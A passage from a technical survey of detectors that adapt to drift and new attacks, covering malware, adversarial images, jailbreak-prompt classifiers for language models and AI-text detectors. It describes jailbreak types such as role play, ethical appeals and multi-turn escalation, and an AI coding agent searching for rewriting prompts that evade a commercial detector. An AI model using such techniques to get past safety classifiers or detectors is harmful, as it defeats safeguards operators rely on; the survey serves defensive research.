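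Every month, CITADEL also ranks the new programs for labelling by the sum of three measures: a small gap between the probabilities of the two labels, a large distance from the nearest labelled program, and low confidence. With only two labels, however, the first and third measures are equivalent. If the higher probability is $p$, the gap is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which matches the confidence measure once CITADEL rescales both to run from 0 to 1. The ranking therefore counts uncertainty twice and distance once.

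With these monthly labels, CITADEL had an F1 of 93.5% on APIGraph, a set of Android programs from 2012 to 2018, and 77.7% on LAMDA, which covers 2013 to 2025. It beat earlier methods by about 1 point on APIGraph and 13 on LAMDA, which suggests the method helps most over long periods. Fresh labels account for much of the performance. Without active learning, and with labels for 30% of the initial training data, the same feature flips gave an F1 of only 66.1% on APIGraph and 34.3% on LAMDA. On a third set, which describes programs from the LAMDA years in a different way, CITADEL reached only 44.9%, even with active learning.

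Wrong pseudo-labels can damage a detector, because it trains on its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes this happening to DroidEvolver, an earlier Android detector that used no new labels after its initial training. Its performance collapsed when researchers tested it with realistic proportions of malware.

The method works best when drift is gradual. Alam and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points that slowly rotate around a centre. A fixed boundary between the groups eventually misclassifies most of the points. But if the detector labels the points and retrains after each small turn, most of its labels are still correct and the boundary turns with the data. If the points made the whole turn at once, most of the new labels would be wrong and retraining would reinforce those errors.

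To help keep the labels accurate, Alam and colleagues give each class its own changing confidence threshold in ADAPT. Malware tends to drift more than harmless software, so a detector's confidence falls faster for malware, and a single threshold would admit many harmless files to the new training set and few malicious ones. They also train on blends of two examples, with labels blended to match, which makes the detector less prone to overconfidence. ADAPT works with decision trees as well as neural networks, and on five collections of Android, Windows and PDF files it outperformed other methods that learn from unlabelled data. *DRMD* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a detector that can decline to classify a risky file and send it to an analyst for labelling.

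### The missing comparison at equal label budgets

REACT, FARM, DyMETER and the framework of Roy and colleagues have not been tested against a detector that selects its own labels. Alam and colleagues compared ADAPT with earlier work on Android malware using the same number of labels, and ADAPT performed better. A similar test between a meta-trained detector and one that selects its own labels would be more informative than another comparison with plain fine-tuning.

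The published scores can't replace that test. REACT's results are AUROCs on data with 10% attacks, while CITADEL's are F1 scores, which change with the base rate. In LAMDA, malware makes up about 37% of all programs but only 23 of the 44,663 from 2025. The methods also need labels at different times. Roy and colleagues' method needs labeled examples of known attacks before deployment, FARM needs about ten from each new family, and CITADEL needs new labels every month. REACT needs none to adapt, though labels were used to measure its performance and, for NSL-KDD, to clean the training data.

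A fair test would give both detectors the same stream of files, the same features, the same number of labels each month and access to all the unlabelled data. Meta-training would be most likely to help early on, when a new service or malware family has produced only a few examples. FARM's results suggest that the advantage may be brief, since its retrained encoder was already clearly better after 100 files than its ten-file prototypes. The two approaches can also be combined by using active learning to choose the support set for a detector meta-trained on support sets chosen in the same way.

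## Adapting to new kinds of adversarial attack

Unlike the attacks in those experiments, which were new to the detectors but not designed to fool them, adversarial examples are made to fool a particular detector. New methods of making them keep appearing. A defender can try to recognise that an input has been altered, or to classify it correctly despite the alteration. A malware detector that looks for traces of tampering may flag legitimate software that has the same traces, such as packed programs. A detector that takes the second approach doesn't need to notice the tampering, but it must still classify a malicious file as malicious however the attacker has changed it.

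### Recognising a new attack from a few examples

Most of this research uses images, which attackers usually alter by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *MetaAdvDet* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) was an early paper that treated detecting altered images as a few-shot problem. Most existing detectors needed tens of thousands of examples, but defenders have very few examples of a new attack.

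Each task pairs real images with images from one attack method. The training is essentially MAML. The inner loop runs 12 gradient steps on a copy of the network, and a master network adds up the query gradients from 30 tasks before each update.

Ma and colleagues used fifteen attack methods, nine for training, five for testing and one for choosing settings. They kept similar methods on the same side of the split, so that a slightly modified version of a training attack could not pass as a new one. The separation isn't perfect, because one test attack, EAD, is a generalisation of C&W, which was among the training attacks. These are the F1 scores on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs:

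| Detector | One shot | Five shots |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, fine-tuned | 0.536 | 0.643 |
| TransformDet | 0.662 | 0.697 |
| NeuralFP | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| MetaAdvDet | 0.685 | 0.791 |

With one example of the attack, neither MetaAdvDet nor NeuralFP did much better than a detector that accepts every image as real. Such a detector would have an F1 of 0.667, because F1 here counts real images as the positives and half of each query set was real, giving a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. NeuralFP also had an unfair advantage, because Ma and colleagues picked its best threshold separately for each task. With only 30 query images, that choice can lift the F1 of even a detector that scores images at random above 0.667.

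With five shots the order reverses, probably because NeuralFP learns only from real images and could not use the four extra attack examples. MetaAdvDet learns from both real and adversarial images, and it improved by more than 0.1. The reversal is good evidence that meta-training helps a detector use a handful of attack examples, but one example was too few on these photographs. One was enough on handwritten digits, where MetaAdvDet reached an F1 of 0.987, compared with 0.840 for the best competing method.

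Detection seems to have depended more on the size of an attack's changes to the image than on the attack's novelty. MetaAdvDet did best on attacks that looked quite unlike the training attacks, scoring 0.811 with one shot on a method that moves parts of the image around. It scored only 0.647 on NewtonFool, which makes small changes of a more familiar kind. A large change is probably easy to learn from a single example, even if it doesn't resemble the training attacks.

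The fairest comparison is with the ordinary network, which had the same architecture, trained on the same kinds of attack, and also adapted on the support set. MetaAdvDet's five-shot lead of 0.148 is therefore due to meta-training, at least for a network with three convolutional layers and no pretraining. The lead shrank to 0.004 in an easier test, where both networks trained on pictures of clothing and then had to recognise the same attacks on digits. MetaAdvDet scored 0.981 with five shots, and the ordinary network scored 0.977.

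### Recovering from an attack and resisting one

Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who has full knowledge of the detector and alters images to fool both it and the image classifier. The attacker crafted these images against the master network. The detector then adapted using one or five labelled examples and had to recognise further images from the same attack. On digits, it reached an F1 of at least 0.92 with one example and 0.99 with five. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it scored about 0.55 with one and between 0.61 and 0.63 with five, which is below what a detector that accepted every image would score.

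Even the good scores measure recovery from an attack rather than resistance to it. The attacker chose the alterations to fool the starting weights $\theta$, but the test scored the adapted weights $\theta'$, which the attacker had no chance to study. Adaptation happened only after the attack had succeeded and somebody had noticed it and labelled examples correctly. An attacker who can query the adapted detector can start again, and in each round the defender needs new labels and misses some attacks.

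Recovery is still worth a lot against attackers who can't respond quickly. A malware author who has already sent a million copies of a file can't change them, so a detector that adapts within an hour can protect everyone who hasn't opened the file yet. Recovery is worth less when the attacker needs to succeed only once, for example to get a single dangerous answer from a chatbot. Adaptation also exposes the detector to poisoning.

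### Staying correct on altered inputs

To measure resistance, the attacker has to move after the detector has adapted. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, built this order into training with a method they call adversarial querying. It solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\epsilon} L\big(F_{A(\theta,S)},\,x+\delta,\,y\big)\Big]$$

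Here $A(\theta,S)$ is the weights after adapting on the support set $S$, and $F$ is the network with those weights. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to a query image $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause in the adapted network. The outer minimum is taken over the starting weights, to keep that loss low.

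In each training episode, the network adapts on unaltered support images. The attack then searches for the changes to the query images that most hurt the adapted network's performance, and the outer loop updates the starting weights using the altered images. The query loss estimates performance after deployment, so it has to include the attack if the network is to perform well under attack. Altering only the support images would instead train the network to do well on clean images after learning from altered ones. Altering both sets doubles the number of attacks to compute and brought no improvement in tests with MAML. On miniImageNet, accuracy under attack was 22.6% with both sets altered and 23.1% with only the query set altered.

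The next table gives accuracy on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks. Most rows use R2-D2, a meta-learning method that refits only the last layer of the network. ADML is an earlier robust version of MAML.

| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meta-learning | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, then a few-shot classifier | 39.1% | 25.3% |
| ADML | 47.8% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial querying | 57.9% | 31.5% |

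Ordinary meta-learning offered no protection. *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, a 2020 study of few-shot image classification, found MAML and prototypical networks similarly vulnerable. Adding adversarial training only at the adaptation stage helped little, raising an ordinary MAML model's accuracy under attack from 0.03% to 1.55%. A few examples therefore can't supply robustness that the starting weights lack.

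Adversarial querying lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 15 points, and the network still misclassifies more than two thirds of attacked images. Searching for harmful changes also slows training. An epoch took 2.7 times as long for R2-D2 and 4.7 times as long for MetaOptNet, another method that refits the last layer. Adaptation after deployment takes no more computation than before, because adversarial querying leaves the support images unaltered. With one shot instead of five, adversarial querying's lead over conventional adversarial training shrank to 2.9 points for R2-D2 and disappeared for prototypical networks.

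The objective doesn't depend on how the attacker finds $\delta$, so in principle it covers any method that respects the limit. Training has to approximate the maximum with one particular search, but the resulting robustness carried over well to new methods of attack, though much less well to larger changes. R2-D2 kept an accuracy of 31.9% against a different method within the limit and 30.3% against a more thorough version of the training attack. Its accuracy fell to 14.5% against DeepFool, which can make larger changes.

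Limits on how much an attacker can change an input are hard to set for malware and text detectors. For images, Goldblum and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, but a malware author can add any number of bytes to a file as long as the program still runs.

Adversarial querying also adapts to new classes, not to the attack. Its support sets contain ordinary images, and all of its resistance comes from training before deployment. A detector trained this way could learn new software from a few clean files without losing its resistance, provided that the attacker's options stay the same. Restricting MAML's adaptation to its last layer raised accuracy from 33.5% to 40.1% on ordinary images and from 23.1% to 25.2% under attack, which fits the earlier evidence that most of the performance comes from features that stay fixed during adaptation.

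### Practising on many methods of attack

*MAD* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) adapts a network to the attacks themselves. It applies 30 attack methods to digits and CIFAR-10 photographs and uses the resulting images for Meta-AT, a meta-learning form of adversarial training. Each support set mixes clean images with images from five attacks, and the query set uses one of those attacks. When new attacks appear, the network fine-tunes on a few examples and then has to classify further images correctly.

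On CIFAR-10, Meta-AT restored 73.0% of the accuracy lost to attacks absent from training, compared with 62.7% for conventional adversarial training. Meta-AT was also more accurate on clean photographs, at 88.6% against 82.8%, though both were below the undefended network's 94.8%.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of meta-training, because only Meta-AT received examples of the new attacks. A conventionally trained network might have closed much of the ten-point gap if it had been fine-tuned on the same examples. ATTA, another method in the comparison, classified clean CIFAR-10 photographs with 10.2% accuracy, about what random guessing among ten classes would give, so its training had evidently gone wrong.

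Peng and colleagues also fixed the attack images in advance. They made them against an undefended network and kept those that fooled it, so no attacker tried to fool the network that Meta-AT produced. The test therefore measures recovery again, this time in classification. Their main measure makes Meta-AT look even better because it also counts speed, multiplying the restored share by $e^{-t}$, where $t$ is the running time in hours. Conventional training took 2.73 hours, which reduces its 62.7% to about 4%, while Meta-AT keeps about 71%. But the roughly one minute counted for Meta-AT appears to include only its adaptation, not the meta-training.

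Later work also treats attacks as tasks. *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses meta-learning to find features that stay the same across attacks, in the hope that they will also stay the same under an unknown one. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues, 2025) applies MAML to radio receivers that have to identify how a signal encodes its data while a hostile transmitter adds faint interference. An attacker who can't inspect the receiver's network has to develop the interference on a substitute, so each task combines one attack method with one substitute network.

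Owfi and colleagues pair five attack methods with eleven substitute models, then train on 50 of the 55 combinations and hold out five for the final test. Each method occurs in eleven combinations, so every method still appears in training. The test measures whether the defence carries over to new pairings, on signals from a different and more difficult dataset, but not whether it works against a new attack method.

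Radio receivers can get a few correct labels from a new environment with almost no effort, because transmitters can send pilot signals whose content the receiver knows in advance. Other detectors, such as those for malware, have no comparable source of labels. After deployment, Owfi and colleagues use pilot signals, together with many unlabelled signals, to make the features of old and new signals hard to tell apart.

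### Detectors of manipulative prompts

Since 2024, much of the interest in new attacks has moved to jailbreaks, prompts that manipulate a language model into giving answers its developer has tried to prevent. They fall into recognisable types, such as role play or appeals to ethics, and people keep inventing more. A natural test is to leave one type out of training and see whether the detector still catches it.

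In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, a small pretrained language model, in the ordinary way and tested it on types of jailbreak left out of training. When every type was in training, it missed 1.7% of jailbreaks. It missed 4% of role-play prompts when role play was left out, 8% of ethical appeals when those were left out, and none for two other omitted types.

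These figures are probably too favourable. Most of the type labels came from a classifier that was right only a little over 80% of the time, so some prompts of the type left out probably stayed in the training data. Three of the five types also belong to one broader group, in which the attacker claims that the model has special permissions, so leaving out one of them still left two similar types in training. The ethical appeals had no such similar types and were the hardest to catch.

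A more distinct attack can defeat a detector almost completely. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes a detector that uses the internal activity of the model it protects, which handles both text and images. A small network compresses that activity to 256 numbers, $z$. One version of the detector then computes the score

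$$s(x) = \lVert z - z^{\text{benign}}_{(k)}\rVert - \lVert z - z^{\text{malicious}}_{(k)}\rVert$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training example of each kind. A prompt scores high if it lies closer to known attacks than to known harmless prompts.

The score uses both distances because an unfamiliar prompt may be harmless. An earlier anomaly detector, JailDAM, learned only from harmless prompts. Its precision dropped from 0.95 to 0.57 when the test included harmless prompts from new sources, such as questions about medical images. Training it on known attacks as well raised its AUROC on a mixed test from 0.789 to 0.915.

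On that test, which included one attack family absent from training, the nearest-neighbour detector reached an AUROC of 0.977 with the model LLaVA. It caught 94% of attacks and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless prompts. Half of the test prompts were attacks. If attacks made up 1% of traffic, only 9% of the prompts flagged at those rates would be attacks, so an operator would need a much stricter threshold.

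The detector, which was never meta-trained, was then tested on conversations that begin harmlessly and become malicious over several turns. Its accuracy on them was 11.2% when its training data contained no such conversations, and rose sharply when 5 to 10 examples were included. Performance on the earlier attacks held up.

The proposed explanation is that the attacks differ from one another in only a few directions in the compressed space, so a few examples are enough to locate them. If the attacks vary in $r$ directions, the number of examples needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the score, with confidence $1-\delta$, is said to be

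$$n \ge C\,\frac{r+1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For $r=2$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, this gives about $44C$. To match the observed 5 to 15 examples, $C$ would have to be between about 0.1 and 0.3, but nobody measured $C$. The sketched proof also bounds one part of the error by $\sqrt{256/n}$, up to a constant, which seems to require far more examples. The formula is best read as a plausible explanation of why so few examples can be enough.

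The new examples probably helped mainly by changing the compression. The default setting is $k=50$, so if the experiment used it, adding five examples could at most have made the attack that was 45th nearest the 50th nearest. Retraining the small network with those examples included could have moved the whole group of conversations away from the harmless prompts. Retraining takes little compute, but the operator has to keep the old training data.

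In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) also started from one example of each type of attack. They had a language model write about 1,000 prompts similar to each of six observed jailbreaks, one per type, then fine-tuned a safety classifier on the results. The success rate of attacks of the same types fell more than 240-fold. It fell more than 15-fold for modified versions that the classifier had not trained on, such as a familiar type of attack in a different code. They set the threshold to keep the refusal rate the same as before, and refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly.

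Generating more prompts helped a lot, and fine-tuning the classifier worked better than including similar attacks as examples in its prompt. But the modified attacks were variations chosen in advance, so this too tests recovery. It also assumes that the operator can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, which is the hard part if an attack looks harmless.

Adapting to harmless prompts may be harder than adapting to attacks. In Shire and Kim's tests, training on 419 harmless prompts barely reduced false alarms on prompts from other sources. Jailbreaks of one type share a strategy, so one or a few can represent the rest, while harmless prompts have little in common with one another.

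### Whether meta-training is still needed

Results from the prompt detectors suggest that meta-training is often unnecessary when a large pretrained model supplies the features. For LLaVA, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.961 on the raw internal activity, before any compression, so most of the ability to rank attacks above harmless prompts came from the pretrained features. For a third model, InternVL, the AUROC was only 0.846 on the raw activity and rose to 0.930 with the trained compression, which leaves more room for meta-training to help. MetaAdvDet had no pretrained features, and there meta-training clearly beat fine-tuning.

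Generated examples also weaken the case for meta-learning. Meta-learning prepares a detector in advance to learn from few examples of an attack, whereas Peng and colleagues' method generates more examples once the attack has appeared. This works for jailbreak prompts because a language model can imitate them convincingly. It is harder for malware, where each generated file has to run and still do harm, and for network attacks, where a realistic imitation needs a realistic network.

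Meta-training on prompts needs many different tasks, which are in short supply. Hawkins and colleagues listed 15 jailbreak patterns, but only five had enough examples for a test. A detector meta-trained on those five would practise on only five kinds of change, however many support sets an engineer drew from them.

None of these studies compares a meta-trained prompt detector with an ordinary one on the same pretrained features, so meta-training might still reduce the number of examples needed from ten to two. That could matter when each example is a successful attack on a real system. A convincing test would hold out whole types of attack, give both detectors the same examples and generated variants, and let the attacker try again against each adapted detector.

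## Adapting detectors of AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text must adapt as companies release new language models, users rewrite AI text to evade detection, and human writing drifts. When a new model comes out, anyone can prompt it for a hundred texts and be sure of their labels, although *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* cautions that detectors usually target only part of what language models can produce. Text from a private rewriting tool is harder to collect because it arrives mixed with other text, and verified human writing from recent years is the scarcest of the three.

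The main experiment with MAML concerns another change, a move to a new kind of writing, such as from Reddit posts to news. This affects both the human and the AI text, and detectors handle it very poorly.

### New versions of language models

*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 detection methods on 29 versions of 7 model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku and Llama 2. Some versions were official updates, and others were copies of Llama 2 that developers had fine-tuned or pruned (shrunk by removing weights). Each version supplied 750 texts, from news articles to peer reviews. All 14 methods struggled with the changes, and within a family, text from the more capable versions tended to be harder to detect.

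One of the best-known methods, Fast-DetectGPT, needs no labelled training texts. It uses a language model to compute the log-probability of a text $x$ and compares it with the log-probabilities of alternative wordings that the same model proposes:

$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}$$

Here $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for the alternatives. AI text tends to score high because language models favour probable words. But the score depends on how closely the scoring model resembles the one that wrote the text. The AUROC was 0.91 for the March 2024 version of Claude 3 Haiku and 0.65 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

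EvoBench summarises such losses in one number. If $\mu$ is the average change in AUROC from a family's base version to its other versions, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those changes, the score is $100\,\mu/(\sigma+1)$. Two falls of 0.10 and 0.26 give −16.7, while two equal falls of 0.18 give −18. The score is close to the average change in percentage points, but an uneven decline scores slightly better than a steady one with the same average.

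Yu and colleagues found that adding text from the first version of each model family to a detector's training data helped it detect later versions. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on text from one model and tested them on text from another. A detector trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of sentences from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but detectors transferred better among five Gemini models. Detectors also transferred better between two models when a simple classifier had more trouble telling their sentences apart (the correlation was 0.755). A detector may therefore need less adaptation for a new model from a familiar family than for one from a new company.

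*Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026) trains a detector to separate general signs of AI writing from the traces of particular models, aiming to make adaptation unnecessary. The detector's advantage over other methods grew with the variety of models in the training data. A meta-trained detector needs the same variety, since each model can serve as a task.

### Meta-training on kinds of writing

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, first tested a simple baseline. They fine-tuned all the weights of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with up to 355 million weights, to separate human from AI text. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected practically all the peer reviews written by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. A detector designed for such reviews caught 63.5% of the GPT-4o reviews and 59.7% of the Gemini ones, but it used the training data only to set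 its threshold.

The same baseline did badly on unfamiliar writing. MAGE is a collection of ten kinds of text, such as news summaries, stories and restaurant reviews, with AI versions from 27 models. Shen and colleagues trained the baseline on nine kinds and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for all ten. It gave 60.4% of the human texts a probability of at least 95% of being AI-written, so at the usual threshold of 0.5 it would wrongly label most human writing in an unfamiliar genre as AI-written.

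AUROC partly hides the problem. A detector trained on MIRAGE, another collection, had a respectable AUROC of 0.920 on academic texts from a third collection, FAID. But with the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 4.2% of the AI texts.

To adapt the detector, Shen and colleagues used first-order MAML, the version without second derivatives, together with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a large weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

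$$W' = W + sBA$$

Training changes only $B$ and $A$, while $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and columns, it has a million weights. With the rank of 16 used here, $B$ is 1,000 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 1,000, so together they have 32,000. Across the whole detector, training could change 2.6 million weights, about 0.7% of the total. Storing a separate adaptation for every customer or genre therefore takes little space.

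Each kind of writing was one task. In each round of meta-training, the inner loop took three gradient steps on ten human and ten AI texts, and the outer loop scored the adapted detector on 16 further texts of each class. Meta-training ran for 2,000 rounds but covered only nine tasks. The detector then adapted to the tenth kind of writing, again with three steps and ten texts per class.

A second test used HC3, an early collection of human and ChatGPT answers in five fields, so both the writing and the AI model differed from the training data. These are the average results, with the last row explained below:

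| Detector | New kind of writing, AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | HC3, AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 0.934 | 58.8% | 0.988 | 89.6% |
| MAML with LoRA | 0.938 | 62.5% | 0.989 | 86.0% |
| Both combined | 0.947 | 69.0% | 0.989 | 92.1% |

On its own, the meta-trained detector gained 3.7 percentage points on average on MAGE and lost 3.6 on HC3, but results varied widely by genre. Detection rose from 27.4% to 44.8% on news summaries and from 55.2% to 73.8% on stories, but fell from 66.2% to 48.4% on Reddit explanations and from 88.8% to 64.2% on HC3's general questions. An operator has no obvious way to know beforehand which genres adaptation will help.

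The combined detector did better. If $p_b$ is the probability from the baseline and $p_m$ the one from the meta-trained detector, the combined score is

$$\hat p = w\,p_b + (1-w)\,p_m, \qquad w = 2\,|p_b - 0.5|$$

The adapted detector gets less weight when the baseline is more confident. The baseline was nearly certain on 99.4% of the MAGE texts, so the adapted detector mostly separates texts that the baseline scores almost equally. Suppose the baseline gives two texts 0.99 each, and the adapted detector gives them 0.9 and 0.2. The combined scores are 0.988 and 0.974, so a threshold between them can now distinguish the texts.

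But the combination can't correct the baseline when it confidently labels a human text as AI-written. A baseline probability of 0.95 or more always leaves the combined score at 0.855 or above. At a threshold of 0.5, the combined detector would still flag at least 60% of the human texts. Its improvement depends on a much higher threshold, which the experiment set separately for each kind of writing, using the labels of up to 500 human test texts. Ten human examples are far too few to set that threshold. Shen and colleagues also picked the weighting after comparing several on the same MAGE tests, so the smaller gain of 2.5 points on HC3 is probably the fairer estimate.

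### What the ten examples contribute

On HC3, the meta-trained detector caught between 86.4% and 87.7% of AI texts at a 1% false-positive rate, whether it was given 5, 10, 20 or 50 examples per class. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the gain comes mainly from the starting weights rather than the particular examples. That would fit the evidence for feature reuse in image networks.

This reading would explain a gain, but HC3 showed none. At each of the four sizes, the meta-trained detector on its own caught fewer AI texts than the baseline. Perhaps three small gradient steps barely change the detector, whatever examples it receives. Scoring the meta-trained weights before any adaptation would help decide between these explanations, as would varying the number of examples on MAGE, where adaptation did help on average.

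Shen and colleagues also did not fine-tune the baseline on the same ten examples per class, or give it any other labelled text from the new kind of writing. The 3.7-point difference on MAGE could therefore come from meta-training or simply from having labels.

FAID, which sorts text into human, AI and mixed, comes closest to testing ordinary fine-tuning. The baseline, trained on student theses and paper abstracts, classified 72.7% of texts correctly when tested on essays for an English-language exam. Further fine-tuning on labelled essays from FAID's validation set raised this to 91.5%. When the essays also came from unfamiliar AI models, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.7% to 88.2%. These gains look far larger than MAML's, but the measure and the supply of labels differ, so they don't show that fine-tuning would outperform MAML with ten examples.

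FAID also suggests that a new kind of writing hurts detection more than new AI models do. When the only change was three new model families, the baseline's accuracy was 92.7%, against 93.7% on familiar data. A new kind of writing reduced its accuracy by about twenty times as much. Ren and colleagues found larger losses from new models, but they classified single sentences, which carry much less evidence than whole texts.

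### Moving an average or matching a style

Since AI text from a new public model is easy to generate, a detector could adapt with that class alone. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, do this with class averages, which work like prototypes. They trained an encoder so that texts of the same class have similar embeddings. For a text with embedding $z_i$ and another of the same class, $z_j^+$, the loss is

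$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j^+)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest texts. The loss falls as the matching pair becomes more similar relative to the other texts in the comparison. The encoder then stays fixed. To cover a new model, Sandhan and colleagues generated about 25 texts with it and updated only the average of the AI class. Detection improved substantially for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

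The update takes almost no computation, but it can raise the false-positive rate. Suppose human texts average 2 on a one-dimensional embedding and AI texts average 8, so the dividing line is at 5, halfway between them. If the new model writes more like people and lowers the AI average to 4, the line moves to 3, and a human text at 3.5 is misclassified as AI. A defender who adapts with AI text alone should therefore recheck the detector on human text.

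The encoder itself can fail on a new kind of writing. Sandhan and colleagues trained it on RAID, a collection of over 6 million texts from 11 language models. On academic abstracts from another collection, the detector caught 98% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 2% of human ones, probably because RAID also includes abstracts. On M4, which adds informal sources such as Reddit, it caught 4% and wrongly flagged 1.84%, so it classified nearly every text as human. A new AI average could fix this if the encoder still placed human and AI texts in separate groups. But the M4 experiment didn't include adaptation, and error rates at one threshold aren't enough to tell whether the groups were separate.

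Adding quotation marks and an attribution made this detector miss 8.5% of AI texts, and typing errors made it miss 3.3%. An algorithm with full access to the detector could disguise 99.3% of texts, but it turned them into gibberish. Sandhan and colleagues didn't test fluent rewriting by another language model, which a person trying to evade detection would be more likely to use.

An older method faced that test. Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations*, trained an encoder on Reddit comments by five million people. The encoder learned to place comments by the same person close together, even when they were written months or years apart, so it had to rely more on style than on topic. It needed no AI text in training. To detect a given chatbot's writing, the method compares new texts with a few samples from that chatbot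 and flags the new texts that are similar in style.

Rivera Soto and colleagues measured performance by the AUROC over false-positive rates up to 1%, rescaled so that random scoring gives 0.5. With ten short texts in each sample, the style encoder scored 0.958, a prototypical network 0.948 and MAML 0.685. The prototypical network and MAML were meta-trained on text from two early language models, GPT-2 and OPT, while the test used text from later models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4.

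MAML did poorly, but the comparison was not quite fair to it because its underlying model can process only 512 tokens, or about four of the ten texts, while the other two methods combine all ten. Rivera Soto and colleagues also suspect that MAML overfitted the small support samples. Prototypes did nearly as well as style matching, so the results count against gradient-based adaptation more than against meta-learning. All these scores assume that the detector also has ten texts, roughly a thousand words, from the same unknown writer, which is much more evidence than one short comment provides.

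Both the style encoder and the prototypical network caught fewer AI texts at low false-positive rates as an automatic paraphrasing tool reworded a larger share of those texts. Adding a paraphrased copy of the chatbot's samples to the support set reduced this drop in detection. This defence takes little effort, but the defender used the same paraphrasing tool as the attacker. If the attacker used a private tool or a secret prompt, the defender would have to guess how the texts had been reworded.

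### Learning from a batch without labels

Text from an unknown rewriting tool may still be recognisable when many samples are examined together. Ren and colleagues describe two professors who asked students to admit to forbidden use of AI. An unusually large share of the replies contained the phrase "sincerely apologize". A contrite student could have written any one of those emails, but together they suggested that many students had used a chatbot to write their apologies.

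Their method of test-time adaptation uses this similarity. It starts with text known to be human and a batch of unlabelled text, and looks for a classifier that accepts all the known human text as human while accepting as little of the batch as possible. Suppose shares $\lambda_H$, $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_R$ of the batch are human, ordinary AI and rewritten AI text. If the classifier accepts shares $a$ and $r$ of the two AI kinds, it accepts this share of the whole batch:

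$$\lambda_H + \lambda_A\,a + \lambda_R\,r$$

The first term is fixed, because a classifier that accepts all known human text also accepts the human text in the batch, provided that both come from the same distribution. The total therefore falls only when the classifier rejects AI text. In a batch of 500 human, 300 ordinary AI and 200 rewritten AI sentences, the lowest possible number of acceptances is 500, and a classifier reaches it only by rejecting all 500 AI sentences, for which it needs no labels. This argument assumes that some classifier can separate human from AI text perfectly.

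The method alternates between estimating what share of the batch is human-written and training a small language model. In each round it sets aside that share of the batch, choosing the texts that look most human, and treats the rest as AI-written. Training takes about 20 minutes on one GPU.

To create hard cases, Ren and colleagues used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to search for rewriting prompts that fooled a given detector. The agent tried a prompt on 15 abstracts, studied which results passed as human, and revised the prompt. Ten candidate prompts were enough to fool Pangram, the commercial detector. In the October 2026 version of the study, Pangram caught 96.0% of ordinary AI text but only 27.0% of the rewritten AI text, while the adapted detector caught 93.3%.

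The full contest had three rounds. The first used a prompt aimed at Pangram, and in the other two the agent targeted Ren and colleagues' own detectors. Before each round, an ordinary detector received labelled examples of all earlier attacks. The agent found this detector increasingly hard to beat and needed 35 candidate prompts by the end, but it succeeded. In the last round, the ordinary detector caught only 49.2% of AI sentences, while the adapted detector caught 99%.

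As with the image detectors that adapt to an attack, these figures measure recovery. The adapted detector had already trained on unlabelled text from the new prompt, while the ordinary one was tested on a prompt designed to evade its current version. The adaptive method can also be evaded when its batch contains no rewritten text. Its advantage is that the detector can recover without anyone having to identify and label the attack first.

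Adaptation was less often necessary on RAID. An ordinary detector already caught at least 95% of AI texts under most of the collection's simple attacks, such as swapping synonyms or altering spelling, and adaptation usually made it slightly worse. The clear exception was replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, where adaptation raised detection from 60% to 100%.

### False positives and batches with little AI text

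The comparison between 93.3% and 27.0% leaves out how often each detector mistakes human writing for AI text. Pangram's average accuracy over human and AI text was 63.5% on the rewritten abstracts, which implies a false-positive rate of about zero. The adapted detector's figures for the last round imply a rate of about 10%. Ren and colleagues' ordinary detector had nearly the same rate, so adaptation didn't cause these errors. Pangram flags text less readily than the adapted detector, and a lower threshold might have let it detect more AI text.

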